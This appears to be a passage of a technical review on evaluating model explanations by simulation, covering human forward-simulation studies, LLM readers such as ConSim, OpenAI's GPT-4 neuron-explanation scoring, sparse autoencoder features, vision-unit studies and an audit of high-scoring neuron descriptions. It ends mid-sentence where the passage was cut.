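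The study about raising an attribute had 80 online participants, 20 per group. They saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and were asked whether a longer one would cost more. Three of the groups also saw an importance score for each measurement, from LIME, SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each measurement. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% intervals for people.

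| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5 | 99.7 | 69.4 ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5 | 64.9 | 41.4 ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 53.5 | 63.5 | 45.7 ± 7.2 |
| None | 55.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 ± 5.6 |

LIME was far ahead for both agents and people, although people with LIME scored 25 to 30 points lower than the agents. Its lead makes sense because LIME estimates how the price changes near the item, so the sign of one number gives the answer, whereas a positive SHAP score doesn't have that meaning. The order of the other three is noise, because it matches the human results for the agent trained on 16 examples and is reversed for the agent trained on 1,000.

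In the study of flawed data, the ordering of the conditions was again the same for agents and people, but agents scored higher in each one. Agents reached 100% with SHAP or GAM, 76% with LIME and 67% with only the model's predictions. People reached 67% with SHAP, 64% with GAM, 48% with LIME and 41% with only the predictions.

The match is less convincing for forward simulation, where Chen and colleagues compared agents with Hase and Bansal's students. Both groups did best with LIME, then Anchor, then no explanation. But the agents had explanations for the test items, so they could copy LIME's estimate of the network's output, a leak that the students' forward test was designed to prevent. Much of LIME's early lead came from this leak. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 examples fell from 94.2% to 86.3%, below the 89.2% it reached with Anchor.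 The gap between LIME and Anchor is within the margin of error, but LIME also trailed after 32 and 100 examples and led only after 1,000.

### Information and usefulness

Chen and colleagues say that their agents measure only "predictive information", and that an agent's accuracy does not estimate how useful an explanation is to a person. An explanation contains information about a decision if some procedure can use it to make better predictions. It is useful to people only if they can find such a procedure in the time they have and carry it out correctly.

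With LIME in the furniture study, the procedure was simply to check the sign of one number. An agent reached 92.9% after four examples. Many participants found the procedure too, but others didn't, so their results varied much more than in the other groups. In earlier trials, people had struggled when an item had three or more measurements, so the final study used only two. When the instructions described importance scores in more detail, several participants took the description as a strategy and assumed that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. An agent gets no instructions to misread, and learns what the numbers mean from the correct answers.

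For the same reason, an explanation can be informative and still mislead people. If an explanation always argues for the opposite of the model's decision, a trained agent learns to reverse it and predicts perfectly, but a person who trusts it gets every prediction wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure whether an explanation is faithful, and advise researchers to check this separately.

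An explanation can also help a newcomer without helping a well-trained agent. In another experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, explanations improved a student's score at predicting a question-answering model by 7.9 points after 250 examples, 2.9 points after 4,000 and not at all after 16,000. The type of explanation stayed the same, but the student had less to learn from it after seeing more examples. A low score from a trained agent therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is useless to people, especially in areas where people learn faster than the network.

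### Readers that only see a prompt

A general language model can act as the reader without any training on the subject model's decisions. It interprets an explanation in its ordinary sense, so an explanation that argued for the wrong answer would probably mislead it as it would a person. But it also has a lot of prior knowledge about the task. Some studies, including *ALMANACS* and *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), use such readers to study language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

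In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations based on concepts, which are directions in a model's internal activity. Their subject models sorted biographies by profession, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. They found concepts with a sparse autoencoder and four older techniques that also break activations into components. They described concepts in two ways, the simpler of which was to list the five words that activated each concept most. For one model, the concepts that counted towards "dentist" included one with words such as "dental" and "tooth", and another with "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Anyone could guess the first, but the second gives information about this particular model, which may be more likely to label someone a dentist if their biography mentions India.

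The main reader was GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt described the task and listed the possible classes. Depending on the version, it could also contain the important concepts for each class, 20 example texts with the subject model's decisions, and the concepts behind each decision. GPT-4o-mini then predicted the decisions on 20 new texts, for which it got no explanation. The subject model was wrong on half of the 40 texts.

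With real class names, GPT-4o-mini could identify the profession from the biography alone. Poché and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with anonymous labels, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. The table shows the three best techniques and their average accuracy gains, in percentage points, over the same prompt without concepts.

| Prompt contains | Real class names | Anonymous labels |
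|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class | +1.7 | +15.0 |
| Concepts for each class, and examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| Concepts for each class, and examples with their own concepts | −0.5 | +4.4 |

The concepts made almost no difference when the reader saw the real class names, but they made a clear difference when the labels were anonymous. Part of this gain comes from decoding the labels, since a reader with neither examples nor concepts can only guess what "Class_0" means, and a concept described as "surgery, surgical, surgeon" reveals it. In a 2026 replication, Poché and colleagues found that an "explanation" consisting only of the hidden class names beat every real method.

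Poché and colleagues ranked the techniques by how often each led to higher accuracy than another in otherwise identical conditions, counting a tie as half a win. They ran more than 20,000 prompts for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations only by adding components, came first and beat no explanation 65% of the time. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components, each beat no explanation 57% of the time. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition did worse than no explanation. Sparse autoencoder features beat the model's raw neurons only 52% of the time, though the researchers think a more recent autoencoder would have done better. Matrix factorisation also came first when the reader was Gemini 1.5 Flash or Gemini 1.5 Pro, but raw neurons came second with one of these models and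 the sparse autoencoder with the other.

The stated aim of *ConSim* is to find out which explanations are useful to people, with language models as a cheap approximation. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which people and models gave similar results, but admit they have no proof that people would rank the explanation techniques in the same order. Agreement among three language models doesn't prove this either, since the models may share the same strengths and blind spots. The format of the explanations was also chosen to suit models. The prompts showed a concept's importance with one or two plus or minus signs because the language models did better with these in preliminary tests than with numbers or words like "high" and "low".

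## How a neuron description is simulated and scored

The readers in *ConSim* predicted which profession or emotion a model would assign to a text. Two years earlier, in May 2023, OpenAI had prompted GPT-4, then its strongest model, to predict something much smaller, the activation of a single neuron on a single token. GPT-4 based its predictions on short descriptions of each neuron, which it had also written. The neurons came from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each.

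### From excerpts to a description

GPT-4 needs examples of text that activate a neuron before it can describe the neuron. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data, recorded every neuron's activation on every token, and picked the five excerpts with each neuron's highest activations. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. On either account, GPT-4 sees only a tiny sample of the text, chosen for its extreme activations, which amounts to one excerpt in 12,000 by Lee and colleagues' figures.

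Raw activations differ in scale from neuron to neuron. OpenAI sets negative activations to zero, rescales the rest to a range of 0 to 10 and rounds them to whole numbers, as Zhang and Wang explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). If a neuron's highest activation is 6, raw values of −0.1, 0.6 and 4.8 become 0, 1 and 8. GPT-4 receives a few worked examples from other neurons, then the excerpts as a list with one token and its activation per line. When a neuron is active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, a modified prompt picks out the activations above zero so that GPT-4 doesn't have to find them among long runs of zeros.

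This layout takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text, and Lee and colleagues thought it made the excerpts hard to follow. They tried plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations, without the activation values. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the average simulation score for randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, the two layouts scored about the same, at 0.121 and 0.124, a difference well within the margin of error.

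According to Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, OpenAI chose five excerpts because using more did not clearly raise the scores, and including excerpts with weaker activations lowered them. Pichat and colleagues consider five excerpts a partial view of a neuron because they miss much of the variety in the tokens that activate it. In their own study of the same data, they look at 100 tokens per neuron.

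The neurons vary a good deal. One responds to words for movement on foot, such as "ran", "danced" and "tiptoed". Others depend on context. One is active on "had" only in sentences about how things could have gone differently, and another is active on "together" when it follows "get".

### Predicting the activations

In the test, GPT-4 gets the description and excerpts it did not see when writing it, without the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10. For example, GPT-4 described neuron 131 in layer 5 of GPT-2 as active on citations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) compares the neuron's real and simulated activations on a passage with the reference "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)" and finds that they support the description.

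The procedure also needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, which OpenAI did not provide for GPT-4 through its public interface. Lee and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator instead. Their scores can show which prompt works better but are not directly comparable with OpenAI's published scores.

### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true and the simulated activations. Write $a_i$ for the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ for the simulated one, and $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ for their averages over all the tokens in the test. Then

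$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

The result is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the truth, and negative if they tend to be high where the neuron is quiet. Suppose a neuron responds to legal terms, but GPT-4 has described it as "people involved in lawsuits". The test text is "The angry plaintiff left court":

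| Token | True activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| angry | 0 | 0 |
| plaintiff | 8 | 10 |
| left | 0 | 0 |
| court | 2 | 0 |

Both columns average 2. Subtracting this gives −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true activations and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2 for the predictions. Multiplying them pair by pair and adding up gives 60, and the sums of squares are 48 and 80. So

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

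Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, because the top and bottom of the fraction both double. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change it either. This is convenient because a description like "fires on legal terms" contains no information about the neuron's units. But it also means predictions can be wrong about the strength of every activation and still score a perfect 1.

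Other predictions for the same five tokens show what the formula punishes:

| Predictions for the five tokens | Mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | Misses "court" | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 10 | Treats "court" like "plaintiff" | 0.79 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0, 0 | False alarm on "The", misses "court" | 0.53 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | Picks "angry" instead of "plaintiff" | −0.32 |

The second row shows what a simulator might predict from "legal terms". This description fits the neuron better than "people involved in lawsuits" because it covers both words on which the neuron is active. It gets a lower score, though, since overestimating "court" by 8 reduces the correlation more than underestimating it by 2. In a real test the correlation is computed over hundreds of tokens, so one word matters less, but a few very high activations can still determine most of the score.

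Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in the true activations that the predictions capture after the best linear rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

### Choosing the test excerpts

OpenAI scored descriptions on two kinds of test set. Random-only scoring uses five random excerpts (320 tokens). Top-and-random scoring adds five excerpts with very high activations (640 tokens in total).

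Random text is the natural test of how well a description works on ordinary text, but most neurons are rarely active. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. If its activations are independent, the chance that 320 random tokens contain even one is about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the true activations are all zero, and the correlation is undefined because its denominator is zero. Top-and-random scoring guarantees that there are activations to predict, and its results vary less from one sample to the next. However, half of its excerpts are of a kind that is extremely rare in ordinary text, and they resemble the ones from which GPT-4 wrote the description.

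Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason for including the top excerpts. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, there may be no short description of it, so a low score on random text is weak evidence about GPT-4's skill as an explainer. The neuron's highest activations may all be responses to just one of those things. Testing on them gives an idea of how well the method would work if researchers had already found units with a single meaning.

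The choice of excerpts has a large effect on the score. In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) scored a 12-layer GPT-2 that they had trained. On a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation, its neurons averaged 6.3 in top-and-random scoring and 2.7 in random-only scoring. They interpret results on top excerpts as showing whether a neuron responds consistently to what the description names, and results on random excerpts as showing whether it stays inactive on everything else.

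### The ablation score

A correlation treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they would make any difference to the subject model. OpenAI's more demanding measure, the ablation score, runs the subject model with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and checks how much its output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\right]}$$

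Here $m(x)$ is the subject model's normal output on a text $x$, a set of probabilities for the next token at each position. In $m(x, n = s(x))$, neuron $n$ takes the activations the simulator predicted. In $m(x, n = \mu)$, it takes its own average activation $\mu$ on every token, so it carries no information about the text. AvgJSD is the average, over positions in the text, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts.

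Suppose that fixing the neuron at its average activation changes the output by 0.020, and replacing its activations with the simulated ones changes it by 0.005. The ablation score is 1 − 0.005/0.020 = 0.75. A perfect simulation would leave the output unchanged and score 1. A simulation that changes the output by 0.020, as much as the average does, would score 0, and one that changes it more would get a negative score.

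Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard of the two, but say it takes a lot of computation. To calculate a correlation, researchers need only the activations they recorded at the start. For an ablation score, they have to run the subject model again for each description, with the neuron altered. They must also convert the simulator's 0-to-10 predictions into the neuron's own units, which isn't necessary for a correlation. OpenAI compared the two measures, found that correlation was a reasonable stand-in for ablation scoring, and mostly used correlation.

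The ablation score adds a check that the activations the simulator gets wrong matter little to the output. Even a perfect score doesn't show what the neuron is for, as with OpenAI's neuron that is active on full stops. Huang and colleagues, who audited OpenAI's descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), wanted interventions to play a much larger part in the evaluation.

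### The results in 2023

Most of the descriptions scored badly. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8. Pichat and colleagues report an average of 0.15. Scores fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for layer 10 in top-and-random scoring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations on a sample of 400 neurons. It also notes that the order of the excerpts in OpenAI's files reveals which ones have high activations, although GPT-4 did not see that order.

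OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting", and that GPT-4 explained many of the interesting ones poorly. Neurons with high scores tend to have simple behavior, perhaps responding to a single word wherever it occurs.

OpenAI tested how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on single words by predicting its activations from a lookup table. The table holds the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary, and the prediction for any text is the list of its tokens' averages. This method ignores context. For the neuron that is active on "had" in sentences about how things could have gone differently, it predicts the same middling activation for every "had", so a description that mentions the context could do better. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the tokens with the highest averages and scored the description it wrote from those alone.

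The lookup table is a kind of control because it shows what someone can predict without reading a description. Unlike a person predicting without an explanation, though, it uses measurements of the neuron on a large amount of text. A description that scores below the table may still be true and useful to a person, who can't consult thousands of averages. OpenAI also used the comparison to find neurons worth a closer look. According to its statement of contributions, Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons this way, including one that responds to similes.

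OpenAI also paid contractors to write descriptions, and Pichat and colleagues report that these scored better than GPT-4's but still low. If people can't write a good short description of a neuron either, a better explainer may not help much. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly or may stand for things that people have no words for.

GPT-4's descriptions tended to be too broad. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed this first, and also found a neuron for the phrase "don't stop". The description "stop" would be wrong about most uses of the word, but it can still score very well, because nearly every "stop" in the neuron's top excerpts will follow "don't", and the word may not occur at all in five random excerpts. Zhang and Wang report that Gao and other OpenAI researchers returned to this case in 2024 and warned that the problem gets worse as features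 become more specific.

Scores improved when OpenAI had GPT-4 revise its descriptions. GPT-4 generated texts that might contradict its description, the researchers measured the neuron's real activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the description to fit the results. Training subject models with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, also improved scores.

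The effect of model size depended on which of the three models was larger. Larger explainers wrote better descriptions, though the gains were slow. Larger simulators also did better, but still not as well as people. Descriptions of neurons in larger subject models scored lower, which is a drawback for a method meant to help people understand the largest models. Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet", and OpenAI suspects that this is because later layers are harder to explain.

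### Checks with people

Since GPT-4 both writes and reads the descriptions, they could score well for reasons people wouldn't understand, such as odd wording that helps GPT-4 choose which tokens to mark but means little to anyone else. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI therefore asked contractors to compare descriptions, and that the contractors preferred the ones with higher scores.

The contractors' preference for high-scoring descriptions makes it unlikely that high scores come mainly from a hidden code, because people would have no reason to prefer descriptions that work only through a code. But it does not show that a person could predict the activations from a high-scoring description. In Hase and Bansal's experiment and in Baer and colleagues', ratings were a poor guide to how well people could predict, and the contractors' preferences may be no better.

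Lee and colleagues' comparison of prompts offers some further support. Five of the researchers rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, making 240 evaluations for each explainer. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, descriptions from the prompt that used plain text with a list of tokens averaged 4.3, and those from OpenAI's original layout averaged 3.5. These two prompts also had the highest and lowest simulation scores, respectively. With GPT-4, the prompts did not differ significantly in ratings or in simulation scores on randomly chosen neurons. The ratings and simulation scores therefore matched on the differences that were large enough to detect. However, the raters were experts judging their own prompts, and they looked only at neurons with a score above 0.35.

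Nobody knows the right description of a real neuron, so comparing raters with a simulator can only show whether they agree. OpenAI also wrote a small set of "neuron puzzles", which are made-up activation patterns with correct descriptions decided in advance. Lee and colleagues used 19 of them to check how close the explainer came to the intended description with each prompt. The puzzles test the explainer directly, but the patterns people invent may be tidier than those in a trained network.

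### From neurons to features

A further experiment suggested that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI looked for directions in a layer's activity, rather than single neurons, that GPT-4 could describe well. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, the procedure starts from a random direction, for which GPT-4 writes a description and simulates the activations. The researchers then hold the simulated activations fixed and turn the direction slightly so that its true activations correlate better with them. GPT-4 writes a new description, and the process repeats. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that GPT-4 could describe and simulate some directions in the layer far better than a typical neuron. However, high scores are expected because the procedure selects for them,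 and the model may not use these directions for anything.

Sparse autoencoders find directions without using GPT-4, and within months researchers were scoring the resulting features with OpenAI's method. Zhang and Wang describe two such studies from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues found that features scored higher than neurons, random directions, or directions from principal component analysis, though feature scores fell in later layers, as neuron scores had. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored all 4,096 features of one dictionary and concluded that most were interpretable. They chose test excerpts from several levels of activation as well as the top. They also computed a second score from the features' effects on the model's output, so their evaluation covered what a feature does as well as when it is active.

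Bai and Ma point out that Anthropic's version uses much shorter excerpts, which favours units that are rarely active. They trained sparse autoencoders on two models, GPT-2 and their own CRATE, a language model designed to have sparse activations. The table shows the average score of the autoencoder features minus that of the model's neurons, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation.

| Subject model | OpenAI's top-and-random scoring | Anthropic's version |
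|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +6.5 | +38.1 |
| CRATE | −10.2 | +34.8 |

Features score far better than neurons in the right-hand column. In the left-hand column, they score slightly better for GPT-2 and clearly worse for CRATE. Bai and Ma attribute the poor results with long excerpts to the features being inactive on nearly 99% of tokens. Such a feature will typically be active at most once in 64 tokens, so the simulator has many more chances to predict activity where there is none. The advantage of features over neurons therefore depends partly on the length of the test excerpts, and it is risky to compare scores from two papers, even if both describe their method as OpenAI's.

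A high score also doesn't show that a feature has only one meaning, as sparse autoencoder features are supposed to. If a feature responds to five unrelated things and the description lists all five, the simulator can predict the feature's activity perfectly. Zhang and Wang therefore argue that the score measures whether people can put a feature's behaviour into words, and that claims about single meanings need a different test.

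As dictionaries grew, token-by-token simulation came to require too much computation for many purposes. When Anthropic studied dictionaries of up to 34 million features in 2024, its researchers had Claude 3 rate how relevant a feature's description was to the texts that activated it, instead of computing correlations.

Researchers also applied simulation to image models. They had usually checked a description against the images that activated the neuron most, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) criticises for covering only a small part of the neuron's behaviour. The simulator for image neurons is CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. It makes only one prediction per image, which is how well the description fits that image rather than a written activation. This takes much less compute than having GPT-4 write numbers, so *Beyond Top Activations*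 (2025) could compute correlations over 10,000 test images for each of thousands of neurons, whereas OpenAI had used ten short excerpts per neuron.

### Use in 2026

Researchers still use the method in 2026, often with changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used it in their system *NeuronScope* to score descriptions of neurons in three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Average scores range from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model and layer. These are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15, although the subject models are larger than GPT-2 XL. But *NeuronScope* splits each neuron's behaviour into between two and six groups on average and describes each group separately. It then rewrites every description over several rounds to raise its score, which accounts for 0.05 to 0.10 of the total. It also uses texts that activate the neuron strongly. Comparing these scores directly with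 those from 2023 would require scoring the old descriptions on the same texts.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* applies the method to sparse autoencoder features, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. The paper describes one prediction per token, following OpenAI, but the prompt it reproduces calls for a single number per text. A simulator that follows this prompt has to judge which texts activate the feature, but doesn't have to identify the word responsible. Both kinds of score have the same name and formula, but a vague description should score well more easily on whole texts than on individual tokens.

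Elsewhere, only the first half of the procedure, generating the explanation, is still in use. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, still offers OpenAI's explanation prompt with newer models. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page credits Johnny Lin with adapting the prompt and shows it applied to sparse autoencoder features. For one unit in GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". For the same unit, GPT-5 described mentions of a particular basketball player together with runs of repeated numerals. The two explanations are unlikely to both be right. Simulation would be one way to decide between them, but the site lists no score for either.

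### Descent or resemblance

Simulation scoring seems to come directly from the experiments with people, and its name resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's "forward simulation". By 2023 their paper and Hase and Bansal's were well known among researchers who study explanations.

However, there is little evidence for a connection. OpenAI's announcement does not mention simulatability or any experiment in which people predicted a model. It presents the method as a way to automate the manual work of inspecting neurons to find out what they represent, and as part of a larger plan to automate research on AI alignment. The statement of contributions credits William Saunders with the first version of simulation and scoring, and Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. It names no earlier method as a model for either. Lee and colleagues, Bai and Ma, and Zhang and Wang trace simulation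 scoring back only as far as OpenAI's paper.

This evidence shows that automated scoring resembles the human simulatability experiments in design, but not that it was derived from them. Saunders and his colleagues may well have known the older work. They could also have arrived at the test without it, because a description of when a neuron is active is already a prediction, and comparing it with the neuron's recorded activations is the natural way to check it.

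## Predicting an activation instead of a decision

OpenAI's test replaces the person in Hase and Bansal's experiment with a model, which predicts a neuron's activation instead of the subject model's decision. Researchers had already made each change separately. In 2020, Hase and colleagues had a model predict decisions, and another group had people predict activations.

### People predicting activations

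Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. Their unit was a feature map, a grid of activations for one learned pattern at each place in the image. They averaged the grid to get one number per image. Each trial had three steps:

1. The participant sees nine images that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
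2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each extreme of the unit's activations.
3. The participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly, gives a confidence from 1 to 3, and learns the right answer.

The explanation here is the set of reference images, with no description in words. Some trials used photographs as references, and others used feature visualisations, which are synthetic images whose pixels a program adjusts to maximise the unit's activation. In the main experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images, and close to the 50% chance level without references. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 91% and 72%, and experts did no better than lay people. Borowski and colleagues had expected the photographs to be only a simple baseline, because synthetic images were supposed to isolate what a unit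 responds to.

The result without references is also informative. General knowledge helps less in predicting a unit's activation than in predicting a decision about a film review, because a question about a unit has no correct answer apart from the activation itself.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a strongly activating photograph and two copies of it, each with a plain square covering a different part. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation, which makes this a counterfactual test. The explanation was a set of reference images, which were synthetic images, photographs or a mixture, and 50 online participants saw each kind. They were right 66% to 67% of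 the time, compared with 60% for participants who saw no references, so most of their advantage over chance did not come from the explanation. Participants may have assumed that hiding a dog matters more than hiding a patch of sky.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to predict than GoogLeNet (Inception V1).

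In these trials, the test photographs came from the very top and bottom of each unit's activation range. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same references but drew the test photographs from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, which is still higher than the unit's activation on 99% of images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy at less extreme activations.

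This harder test would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its activation range and to something else below it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel argue against this because activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak for the images that activate a unit most strongly. But activations can taper off smoothly even if a unit responds to different kinds of images at different levels.

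### The same task without people

By their estimate, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its makers had tuned to human judgements. Write $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the strongly and weakly activating test images, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the two sets of references. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity between a test image and the images in a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

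$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how confident the choice is. The researchers set $\alpha$ using 5% of the units that people had already been tested on. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The scores correlate with human accuracy at 0.80 for individual units, where noise in the human data limits any measure to about 0.82, and at 0.98 for averages over whole models. The researchers also used the scores to predict how well people would do on untested units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these in each of two models and gave them to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The researchers then scored more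 than 70 million units from 835 models.

This procedure only compares pictures, so it requires no understanding of a description. Its accuracy is close to that of humans, which suggests that people could also do much of the task by visual matching. They might pick the right photograph without being able to say what the unit responds to.

Participants can also succeed by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected by chance, because the weakly activating references showed what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in the 2023 study, 83% to 80%, but subtracting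 these new baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer. The automated measure may share this problem, since it also uses the weakly activating references and its designers checked it against human scores from the same task.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues therefore dropped the two-way choice. Participants saw images that strongly activated a sparse autoencoder feature, with heat maps of where it was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. This is the closest human counterpart to OpenAI's token-by-token prediction, because people have to locate the activity within an item. A score of 50 means that the activation at the clicked place is average for that image. Median scores for the features of six models ranged from 71 to 86. In other trials, participants described the feature and rated their confidence. Confidence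 was highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the least agreement between people's descriptions.

The change of reader and the change of target are therefore separate, and there are examples of all four combinations:

| | Predicts a decision | Predicts an activation |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Hase and Bansal | Borowski and colleagues |
| **Model or program** | Hase and colleagues | OpenAI; Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel |

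### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

A high simulation score shows that a description fits a neuron's activations on the test excerpts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues asked whether the description also fits on other text, and whether the neuron affects the model's output as the description suggests. They counted about 1,700 OpenAI descriptions that scored at least 0.8, more than OpenAI had reported, and drew 300 of them at random.

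They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They tested the two halves of this claim separately:

- **Is the neuron active wherever it should be?** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. Precision is the share of these on which the neuron was active.
- **Is it active anywhere else?** The researchers searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the description. Recall is the share that did.

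The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the faulty or ambiguous ones. Average precision was 0.64, meaning the neurons were inactive on about a third of the examples their descriptions covered. Average recall was 0.50, meaning half of the activity the researchers found was on text the descriptions did not cover. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

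The descriptions were still informative. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Among the 300 descriptions, all of which had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, F1 had almost no correlation with the simulation score (−0.1). A range this narrow hides most correlations, so the result doesn't rule out that a description with a simulation score of 0.9 is better than one with a score of 0.1.

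The audit is stricter than simulation in one respect, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas a few strong activations can determine most of a correlation. A description can be right about the strong activations and still have low recall because it misses many weak ones. The low precision is harder to attribute to this strictness, because the neuron was completely inactive on words that fit its description.

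A high simulation score and low precision can go together for the same reason as in the "don't stop" case, and Huang and colleagues calculate how likely this is. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction $f$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of OpenAI's five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1 - f)^5 \approx 5f$$

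If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the test will include a random excerpt that exposes the mistake only about 0.5% of the time. The audit exposes it immediately because its sentences are based on the description.

The wording of the descriptions also caused difficulties. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether this includes question marks. Any test that starts from a description also tests someone's interpretation of it, in this case GPT-3.5's.

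### Interventions on neurons

The second part of the audit did not use the 300 descriptions. Huang and colleagues took groups of neurons whose descriptions concern the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The groups cover about 80,000 descriptions, or 27% of the total. For each concept, the researchers chose two tasks that the model performs perfectly. One way to test whether neurons carry information about years is this:

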